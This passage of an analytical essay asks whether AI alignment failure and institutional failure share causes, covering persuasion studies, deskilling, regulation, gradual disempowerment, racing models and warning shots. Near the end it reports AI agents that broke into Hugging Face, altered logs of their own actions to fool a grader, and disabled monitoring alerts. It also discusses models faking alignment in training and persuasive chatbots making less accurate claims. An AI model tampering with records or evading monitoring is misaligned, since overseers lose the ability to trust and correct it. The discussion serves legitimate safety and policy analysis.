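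The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. The loss of accuracy may matter more than the changes of opinion. Rival campaigns can all use chatbots, so their effects on the vote may partly cancel out, but voters could still end up believing more falsehoods.

Chatbots also shifted American voters' opinions. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 participants, in which about six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, the effect was nearly 15 points among skeptics of a less polarized ballot measure.

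These are strong experiments, but they establish only one of the conditions needed for AI persuasion to weaken institutions. The British participants were paid to take part, whereas a real campaign has to get people to talk to its chatbot. AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

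AI may damage shared evidence even when nobody is trying to persuade. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) point out that search engines return documents for users to judge, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer. People can then feel that they know something without having weighed any evidence. The argument is conceptual, and part of it depends on the disputed claim that language models only continue patterns in text. But even if that claim is false, a reader who sees one answer has fewer chances to notice that sources disagree.

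### Loss of skill

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The natural explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI.

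This comes closer to institutional harm than the persuasion experiments do, because finding adenomas is part of a clinic's job. But the study was observational, and the clinics performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

Even if AI caused all of it, patients might still benefit overall, because trials have generally found that AI raises detection while it is switched on. Suppose that AI adds g points to the detection rate when doctors use it and costs them d points when they don't. If they use it in a fraction q of examinations, the net effect is

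q × g − (1 − q) × d.

If a clinic lost 6 points in examinations without AI and gained 6 points in those with it, it would gain overall by using AI in more than half of its examinations. It would also be more vulnerable to a breakdown of the AI system.

Losing a skill matters more when the skill is checking the AI. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, distinguishes ordinary deskilling from "capacity dissolution", in which people can no longer explain or challenge the work they have delegated. A doctor can safely stop calculating risk scores by hand, but still has to notice when a score makes no sense. Yao thinks capacity dissolution is hard to see because the output often improves at first. A school that receives better essays may not realize that they no longer show what students understand. The paper is a conceptual analysis and includes no measurements.

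The effect of AI on people's skills depends heavily on how they use it. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different forms of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. An institution may therefore be able to preserve its people's skills if it is willing to give up some convenience.

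### Regulators who cannot evaluate what they regulate

Regulation depends on someone being able to tell whether a product is safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines how this becomes harder as AI systems grow more capable relative to their overseers. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is at the low end of capability, with predictions only slightly better than those of untrained volunteers. Its workings are a trade secret, so a court could solve most of the problem by ordering the company to disclose them. Disclosure helps much less with advanced models that can tell when they are being tested, because even full access to a model's internal numbers and training records does not establish how it will behave outside tests.

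Rost rates six arrangements on criteria such as legitimacy, accountability and the power to correct mistakes. The pattern is suggestive, but Rost is the only rater and acknowledges a serious confounder, which is that the arrangements for the most capable systems are also among the weakest by design. AI companies, for instance, chose to make their commitments voluntary. A large gap in capability and a badly designed institution would produce similar ratings, and six cases are too few to tell them apart.

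The FDA shows that a well-designed regulator can cope with at least some AI. By early 2025 it had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. It publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order recalls, and Rost rates its accountability as strong. But most of these devices do one narrow task, and none used generative AI. A better test would be an equally strong regulator of the most advanced models, but none exists. The FDA's trouble with Elsa also shows that an agency can regulate AI well and still use it badly.

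AI could help regulators too. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has suggested that policymakers could use computer models to compare the likely effects of different rules, though he warns that officials may trust such models too much. An experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues gives some support to the general idea. In it, 991 people answered questions about future events, and an AI assistant improved their accuracy by roughly a quarter. Better forecasts would help institutions notice danger but would help much less with enforcement.

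### Institutions that no longer need people

So far the harm has come from AI making a task harder or making people worse at it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry more about AI doing the tasks well. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US national income pays for labor, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people.

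Citizens have leverage beyond their votes because governments need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. Governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems ran surveillance and weapons, citizens would have much less to withhold. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the result.

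Companies replace workers and governments automate because their rivals do, so this can happen without a misaligned system or a plot. The obvious remedies can make things worse. For example, a state could tax AI profits and give every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden" because it protects people's economic position by making them rely more on the state's goodwill.

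Their main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. Political scientists dispute how general this pattern is. In 2011, Haber and Menaldo reported, using data going back to 1800, that reliance on natural resources does not generally promote dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. If Norway is the better guide, strong institutions can survive after a state stops depending on its citizens for revenue, provided they were built beforehand. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its army and civil service, so oil wealth is not a full test of the argument.

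Retired people are another imperfect test. They supply little labor, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. But they live among workers who expect to retire too, and a government that mistreated retired people would still face opposition from those workers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as describing feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, so society moves toward disaster without serious opposition. He expects conflict and political movements to change that course. His objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider attempts to resist and explain why they might fail. But they don't estimate how often resistance would fail, and past industries have faced strikes, regulation and bans.

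Opposition could also damage institutions. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they fear the bank will fail, and so cause it to fail. He suggests that the greatest disruption may come from people's anticipation of advanced AI. This harm would come before the capability people feared, so measuring what AI systems can do would not predict it.

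Little evidence supports attempts to predict when disempowerment will happen. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that gradually lose the ability to make their own decisions. In the simulation, human capacity falls beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with them. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, and no data from real institutions support them.

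Gradual disempowerment depends mainly on the level of AI capabilities, because AI must be able to replace people, though slower progress would give societies more time to find other ways of keeping governments accountable. It also differs from the institutional failure that would let a misaligned system cause a disaster, because the automated state that Kulveit and colleagues describe might be very efficient, and its rulers would have their own reasons to keep AI under control. Their scenario is best understood as a way for institutions to cause a catastrophe alone, even if every AI system does what its operators ask. It explains less about why alignment and institutions would fail together.

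### Is lobbying an effect of capability or of competition?

Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies have an incentive to oppose regulation that would reduce their future profits. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, but much more of the industry's money appears to oppose strict rules.

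Imagining one change at a time can help identify what causes AI companies to lobby against rules. If AI were just as capable but only one company sold it, that company would still want to avoid costly rules, so lobbying does not require competition. The company might even lobby harder, because it would not have to share the benefit with rivals. Rivals can also campaign together against regulation, as tobacco companies did for decades while competing for customers. If AI companies still competed but AI were not very useful, they would have less to protect and less money to spend on lobbying.

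This makes lobbying look more like an effect of capability, though expected capability matters as well as present capability, because much of the money comes from investors betting on what AI will be able to do later. Competition has more influence on the arguments lobbyists can use, since a company with no foreign rivals could not tell legislators that regulation would hand the lead to China.

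## Could short timelines, fast takeoff or racing cause both failures?

Both failures could also result from conditions that exist before AI damages institutions. The main candidates are short timelines, fast takeoff, racing between developers, and general incompetence at handling unfamiliar problems. Each is a common cause only if it leads to alignment failure and, by a separate path, to institutional failure. Writers on AI risk have usually described one path in much more detail than the other.

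### Short timelines

Short timelines make alignment failure more likely because research takes time. They matter more if each discovery has to build on the last, because hiring more people then can't make up for lost years. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI listed the conditions that he thought humanity must meet to survive. One was that alignment must not require much of this serial work, unless researchers get a lot of time.

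Later years of alignment research are also more useful than earlier ones, because researchers learn most from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and those systems appear late. Ten more years without language models would probably have taught alignment researchers less than two more years of studying them. Short timelines therefore contribute strongly to alignment failure if they cut the later years of research, and less if they cut the earlier ones.

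On the institutional side, Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some later, and these began to apply in August 2025. One of them uses a threshold of training compute to single out models. By then, developers could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while answering, which Bengio and colleagues note may make such thresholds less effective.

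Evidence can go out of date as quickly as laws. Explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of its quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

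These are problems of pace rather than of short timelines. A law can become outdated every year even if dangerous AI is forty years away. Institutions benefit from longer timelines only if they use the time, and they often wait until a danger is obvious. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed agreed thresholds, but reported that this was not happening "organically". But in March 2020, many governments closed schools and businesses within weeks of deciding that COVID-19 was an emergency. For institutions, the time between recognizing a danger and suffering the disaster may matter more than the total time available, which makes short timelines at most a moderate cause of institutional failure.

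Timelines also link the two failures only to the extent that people are unsure when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose that alignment research needs eight years and effective regulation needs six. If advanced AI arrives in four years, both fail. If it arrives in seven, only alignment fails, and if it arrives in ten, neither does. Someone who considers these dates equally likely should put the probability of both failures at 1/3, compared with 2/9 if the failures were independent. The correlation disappears for anyone who knows the date, as it did in the theatre troupe example for anyone who knew about the food.

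### Fast takeoff

People usually solve technical problems by trying something, watching it fail and fixing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when a failure would be fatal. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that developers can't learn from earlier failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems.

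The speed of takeoff determines how many such experiments developers get. Over a ten-year takeoff, they can watch their methods fail on many systems only slightly weaker than a dangerous one, but if takeoff lasts a few weeks, they may see no such failures. Christiano thinks going from AI with a large impact to an unrecognizably changed world is more likely to take years than decades, and might take only months. He thinks this speed makes alignment harder and that society isn't prepared for it, so he treats takeoff speed as a cause of both problems.

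Institutions rely on trial and error too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites aviation, nuclear energy and medicine as fields that developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. Aviation had many crashes to learn from, none so bad that people couldn't apply the lessons. In a fast takeoff, legislators may not get a comparable series of accidents. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh similarly thinks a pause in AI development is more likely if takeoff is slow enough for society to assess the situation first.

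A slow takeoff would give institutions more opportunities to learn and correct themselves than a fast one, but they could still fail. Christiano warns that even if everyone agreed about the risk, the world might well respond in a completely unproductive way.

A very fast takeoff would contribute strongly to both failures, which makes it the most convincing of the four causes, but it is doubtful whether takeoff will be that fast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a milder case. One of its thresholds is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average speed of 2018 to 2024, into one. Doubling the speed of progress would halve the time for correcting mistakes, which is serious but still leaves some time.

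Fast takeoff might even reduce competitive pressure by leaving one developer far ahead. Parikh counts such a lead among the conditions that could make a pause feasible. A developer that is years ahead can spend months on safety without losing its place. A slow takeoff may give rivals time to catch up.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race could lead to disaster. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

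Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Going from total safety to no precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That can decide the race when μ is small, but capability usually decides it when μ is large.

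A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains

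ε × s × e / μ.

The cost of lowering safety is that the team's AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(e × n), so

P(disaster) = 1 − μ/(e × n),

or zero if μ is at least e × n. More teams and more enmity both increase the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which teams have more information. In one, each team knows its own capability, and in the other, all teams know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

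| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks than one that might be strong. When everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, but it takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. If the gap between them is Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

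These patterns have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when μ and e are both low. With two teams and μ = e = 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone's capability is public and 78% if teams know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

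Alignment difficulty hardly appears in this model, since any team can eliminate the risk by choosing total safety. A lower μ could represent it, because if alignment is hard, precautions probably slow a team down more, and dropping them gives it a bigger advantage. A lower μ means more danger in every version of the model, so racing should do the most harm when alignment is difficult and very little when precautions barely slow a team down.

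The model also has no government in it. It describes a path from racing to alignment failure, and a fairly strong one if precautions are costly. But companies are institutions too, so a company that skimps on safety because of a race is already an institutional failure. Part of the link would then be a chain,

racing → companies neglect safety → alignment failure,

instead of two separate effects of racing. A regulator who made every team choose s = 1 could break this chain while the race went on.

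There is a second path if the teams are countries and s is how strict each country's safety rules are. The same calculation then predicts weak rules, because each country fears that its own caution will let another take the lead. Armstrong and colleagues did not develop this version, but Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off. They note that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI industries, particularly if they think others are not adopting comparable ones.

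### Racing in practice

Anthropic made the clearest recent decision of this kind. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, it dropped that commitment. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set of safeguards it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

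Anthropic explained this as a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns and suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

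Anthropic's remaining promises resemble the behavior that the 2013 model predicts. The company says it would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and couldn't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures and its own were weaker. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors when it revised the policy again in July 2026.

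Still, racing was only one of the reasons. Anthropic also said that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others of the danger, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft by the most capable governments. RAND considered its highest security standard "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community. Without competitors, Anthropic would have had less reason to drop its promise, but the ambiguous tests and the security problem would have remained.

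These are also the company's own explanations, and a business that wants to keep selling its product has an obvious motive to blame its rivals. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, several critics said Anthropic had broken a promise that people had based career decisions on. Defenders replied that the policy had always been meant to lead to regulation, and that earlier proposals for such commitments had included an exemption if a less careful competitor was close to overtaking. The exemption suggests that people expected from the start that racing would undermine voluntary promises.

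The decision is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment. It is weaker evidence that racing causes alignment failure, because Anthropic changed its policy for fear that one developer would pause while the others carried on, which it acknowledged had not yet happened.

Governments have also cited competition as a reason for weaker rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety and replaced it with one meant to strengthen American dominance in AI. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win the global race. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months. It presented the delay as part of a plan to make European companies more competitive,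 though it also said that the necessary technical standards weren't ready.

Officials' stated reasons don't prove that a race caused these decisions. Politicians who already dislike regulation will find competition with China a convenient argument, just as lobbyists do. Racing also hasn't prevented every new rule. California, New York and the European Union now require the leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic notes. Under such laws, companies mostly have to disclose what they are doing, which takes them little time. Competition may be a strong obstacle to rules that slow developers down but a much weaker one to transparency rules.

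A participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that political will to slow AI had fallen well short of what many people had hoped. Another replied that AI company leaders help create that will when they tell the public whether a pause is possible. If so, racing affects governments partly through what the racing companies choose to say.

### General incompetence

Soares offers a broader explanation, which is that "the world is derpy", or bad at handling problems in general. In 2022 he put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He thinks many things must go right, from the state of the world to the internal workings of the leading AI company. He accepts that these successes are correlated, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance of achieving them all. He says the world's general "derpiness"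 is the main reason for the correlation.

His logic is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that ten things must go right. There is a 10% chance that humanity will prove competent, in which case each goes right with probability 0.95. Otherwise each goes right with probability 0.3. The average probability for each is 0.365, and multiplying ten of those gives a 0.004% chance of survival. But the correct answer is

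0.1 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 6%.

Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that humanity is competent. Soares also concludes that further problems, however many, can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, which he considers small.

Soares's main evidence is the response to COVID-19. By his account, the American government blocked private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use it. On the technical side, he points out that alignment research receives a tiny share of the AI field's effort, and he thinks most of that research avoids the problems that matter. He also suspects that specialists overlook the correlation because technical researchers know how badly their own field is doing but assume policy is going well, while people in policy assume the reverse.

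General incompetence leads to institutional failure almost by definition. It is less certain to cause alignment failure, because the people who build AI would have to share the weaknesses of the people who govern it. For example, an AI company's managers might be unable to tell a real alignment technique from one that only looks good.

Competence also varies a lot from task to task. During the same pandemic, companies and governments got the first vaccines authorized in the United States within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. AI companies are very good at making models more capable. How well humanity does may depend on whether it gets quick, clear feedback, which would bring Soares's explanation closer to Christiano's.

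AI governance is uneven too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares existing efforts across six dimensions. High-income countries are better prepared overall, and the relatively weak areas include technical evaluation, verifying that companies comply with rules, and holding them accountable. The comparison doesn't show how weak these areas are in absolute terms, so it can't refute Soares. But evaluation and verification both depend on being able to measure what a model will do, and so does alignment research. Poor measurement would therefore be a narrower common cause than general incompetence, and researchers could do more about it.

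Institutions' competence can also change. A commenter on Soares's argument suggested that AI could help institutions improve, but doubted that large ones could change in less than about three years even with that help. If so, the harm from today's incompetence depends on how much time institutions have between the arrival of helpful AI and that of dangerous AI.

### Separate grounds for pessimism

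The researcher David Manheim, by contrast, argued in 2022 that takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment are separate questions, and that what governance must do depends on both. If ordinary training produces aligned systems by default, governments mainly need to help people and AI systems cooperate. If alignment is difficult but achievable, governments have to make sure that every developer uses methods that work. If it requires a mathematical proof that nobody can yet produce, they have to stop almost everyone from building advanced AI.

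A commenter objected that speed and difficulty are correlated. A fast takeoff leaves less time to solve alignment, but the commenter also gave a deeper reason. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky expect AI to improve abruptly once it reaches some core of general intelligence, and they expect the methods that kept weaker systems under control to stop working at the same point. Both expectations often rest on the same analogy. Human abilities leapt ahead of those of other animals, and humans also stopped pursuing what evolution had, in effect, trained them for. The graph would be

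alignment failure ← sudden jump in ability → fast takeoff → institutional failure.

If there is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, it will come from the nature of the technology. Companies and governments can prepare for a jump, but they don't choose it the way they choose to race.

Manheim accepted this account of why Yudkowsky is pessimistic about current approaches to alignment, but said his pessimism about governance was mostly unrelated. He also gave an example in which timelines would not determine takeoff speed. Progress could be fast until machines matched people at most work, stall for years, and then resume at any speed once someone found a new approach. The commenter granted that the underlying difficulty of alignment differs from its difficulty in practice, where time matters, but still thought it was correlated with takeoff speed.

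The commenter was right that difficulty and speed can share a cause, though only for people who believe in the sudden jump. But that doesn't refute Manheim's remark about governance. Someone can expect alignment to fail because of how AI works, and expect institutions to fail based on how they handled COVID-19, without thinking the two failures are connected. They would consider joint failure likely simply because they consider each failure likely. Soares, by contrast, thinks the same incompetence would spoil both efforts. Manheim offered little evidence about Yudkowsky's reasons, so the exchange shows that the two kinds of pessimism can have separate grounds, but not how often they do.

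### How distinct are these causes?

The four causes overlap a good deal. Racing shortens timelines, so a forecaster who raises a risk estimate for both may count the same lost years twice.

Developers who expect a fast takeoff have more reason to race, because even a short lead might become permanent. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that developers have a strong incentive to cut corners if they think they are in a winner-take-all race. Expecting a fast takeoff could therefore lead developers to rush and neglect safety even if the takeoff never comes.

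Incompetence lies partly upstream of racing as well. Competent governments could agree on common rules and remove much of the reason to race, so an uncontrolled race is in part a symptom of institutional failure. It can then make that failure worse, as when a legislature drops a rule because a rival country has none. A causal graph can represent this sequence without a loop by giving each year its own variables:

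weak rules in 2025 → racing in 2026 → weak rules in 2027.

Once institutions and racing affect each other in this way, it is more useful to ask where someone could interrupt the sequence than which of them originally caused the danger. Fast takeoff and short timelines leave less room for intervention, because governments cannot decide whether AI will improve in a sudden jump, and competence that was built over decades is hard to acquire in two years.

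## Can one failure bring about the other, or help prevent it?

Alignment and institutions can also affect each other directly. Weak institutions may leave good safety methods unused, and misaligned systems may mislead the people who oversee them. Both effects make the two failures more likely to coincide. Other effects make them less likely to coincide. A visible failure may push governments to act, and success at alignment can create new problems for institutions.

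### Safety methods that nobody pays for

AI researchers use the term "safety tax" for what a company gives up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. The higher the tax, the more reason the company has to proceed unsafely.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay a safety tax, which Dung and Mai think would defeat two of the techniques. The first is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals. These systems would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. The second is iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems on the results. This takes a great deal of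 human labor. Dung and Mai are unsure whether the condition would also defeat debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

Losing two or three of the seven techniques is serious because the cheap ones that remain tend to fail together. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Companies pay for it anyway because it makes models more useful. Feedback from another AI system is also cheap, as is having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. But all three might fail if a model only pretends to be aligned during training, if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, or if good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations. The expensive techniques avoid most of these weaknesses.

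Suppose the cheap techniques either all work or all fail, with a 20% chance of failing, an expensive technique independently has a 20% chance of failing, and one working technique is enough to prevent alignment failure. A developer that uses both kinds has a 4% chance of alignment failure, while one that uses only cheap techniques has a 20% chance, no matter how many it combines. If weak rules and small budgets lead a developer to skip the expensive technique, they make alignment failure five times as likely.

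Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They ask whether a technique could fail under each condition, not how often it would. Their text and summary table are inconsistent on whether deceptive systems could defeat iterated amplification. When they wrote, nobody had trained a leading model with either of the expensive techniques, and these may have weaknesses that would appear only in practice.

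Governments could pay the alignment tax themselves or make companies pay it. Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects, which would not have to keep up with commercial rivals. Institutions matter less here if RLHF and similar cheap techniques turn out to be good enough, because a government's unwillingness to spend more would then do little damage.

### Misaligned systems and their overseers

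Institutions learn about AI systems largely from tests, logs and monitoring, and a capable system may be able to influence all of them. If a misaligned system behaves well during tests or hides what it has done, its developer is misinformed and may pass the false information on to regulators. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues point out that private companies still control most technical evaluations and that few outside bodies can check them. A system that deceives only its developer may therefore mislead a government as well.

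Some evidence of this comes from July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found altered passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed, though all the changes it saw were small (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not a regulator, but investigators rely on the same records. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

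California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites another case. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Deception that people discover can have the opposite effect, because it tells them that the system is dangerous. In graph G3, institutions fail with probability 0.68 if alignment fails and 0.32 if it doesn't. Now suppose that the 0.68 applies only when misalignment stays hidden, and that institutions which discover it early become more alert and fail with probability 0.2. If they discover three quarters of cases, then

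P(I | A) = 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.32,

which is the same as when alignment succeeds. The two failures would be uncorrelated even though misalignment affects institutions in two ways. A lack of correlation would therefore not prove that misaligned systems leave institutions alone.

### Warning shots

Preventing failures could leave institutions weaker if discovering failures is what strengthens them. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) illustrates this with the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, developers build an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, and because the city survives, nobody stops AI companies from continuing. By 2040 they have built a system that can get around the old safety technology, and it destroys humanity. Without that technology, the first system would have destroyed the city, and the shock might have led to a ban.

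Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to make a ban more likely after an accident or near-accident. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing a given accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and it spares the people who would have been hurt. They also see a reason to prefer making companies liable for accidents over licensing models before release, because licensing prevents more accidents.

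The scenario depends on the near miss in 2030 changing nobody's mind. Cappelen and colleagues accept that near-accidents could be enough to produce a ban. If the developer had to report publicly that its system had tried to destroy a city, people could have both the safety technology and the warning. The scenario is therefore a better argument for disclosure than for tolerating accidents.

Some accidents also make better warnings than others. Cappelen and colleagues expect an accident to do more for a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. But large accidents are less likely to happen, and people tolerate some very large harms, such as the more than one million deaths a year from car accidents. Cappelen and colleagues cite the 1979 Three Mile Island accident as a warning shot that held back nuclear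 power, but American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before it happened.

Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar argument about international rules. They think US–China rivalry and weak international bodies now make binding agreement on advanced AI nearly impossible. A crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging. After the Chernobyl disaster, countries agreed to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments set up the Financial Stability Board and made banks hold more capital.

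In their account, a crisis produces lasting rules when people see it as a shared threat, someone has the recognized authority to act, suitable laws or forums already exist, and the main players have compatible incentives. In 2008 all the major economies had failing banks at the same time, so each government had its own reason to cooperate. Acting quickly also matters, because attention soon moves elsewhere.

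Weak institutions are the most likely to lack authority and suitable forums, so a warning shot would help them less than it would help institutions that were already fairly strong. Wilkinson and colleagues also examine only three crises in detail, which is too few to show how often a crisis leads to good rules, and they treat one of the three, COVID-19, as a cautionary tale.

### When a ban fails

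A warning shot could also provoke a response that makes matters worse. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Grossi (2025) imagines that an accident leads to an attempted ban and AI research loses its funding. A powerful system emerges anyway, more slowly and mostly by improving itself. People understand it less well than if research had continued, and their oversight methods are outdated. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where he suggests that accidents cut off funding for safer designs and left countries running older, less safe reactors.

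He adds that the new system might learn that people had tried to prevent its existence and conclude that they were a threat. This worry seems minor, because the system would find plenty of other evidence that people want to control it.

Some invented numbers show what a failed ban does to the Crucial Scenario. Suppose that an accident in 2030 leads to a ban with probability 0.3, that a successful ban removes the later danger, and that the risk of catastrophe in 2040 is 0.2 without a ban. If bans always succeed, the accident lowers the later risk from 0.2 to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. But if half of all bans fail, and a failed ban doubles the risk to 0.4, the later risk after an accident is

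0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

The accident then brings no benefit. Accident leveraging wouldn't help either, because with these numbers an attempted ban is exactly as dangerous as no ban.

It is far from clear that a failed ban would double the risk. Grossi's argument is strongest if the ban also ends safety research. A government could instead forbid larger models and pay researchers to study existing ones, though the researchers could not study the systems most worth studying, because nobody could build them. A ban that lasted ten years before failing would also give governments that time to prepare. Grossi mentions the delay but does not count it as a benefit.

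### When alignment succeeds

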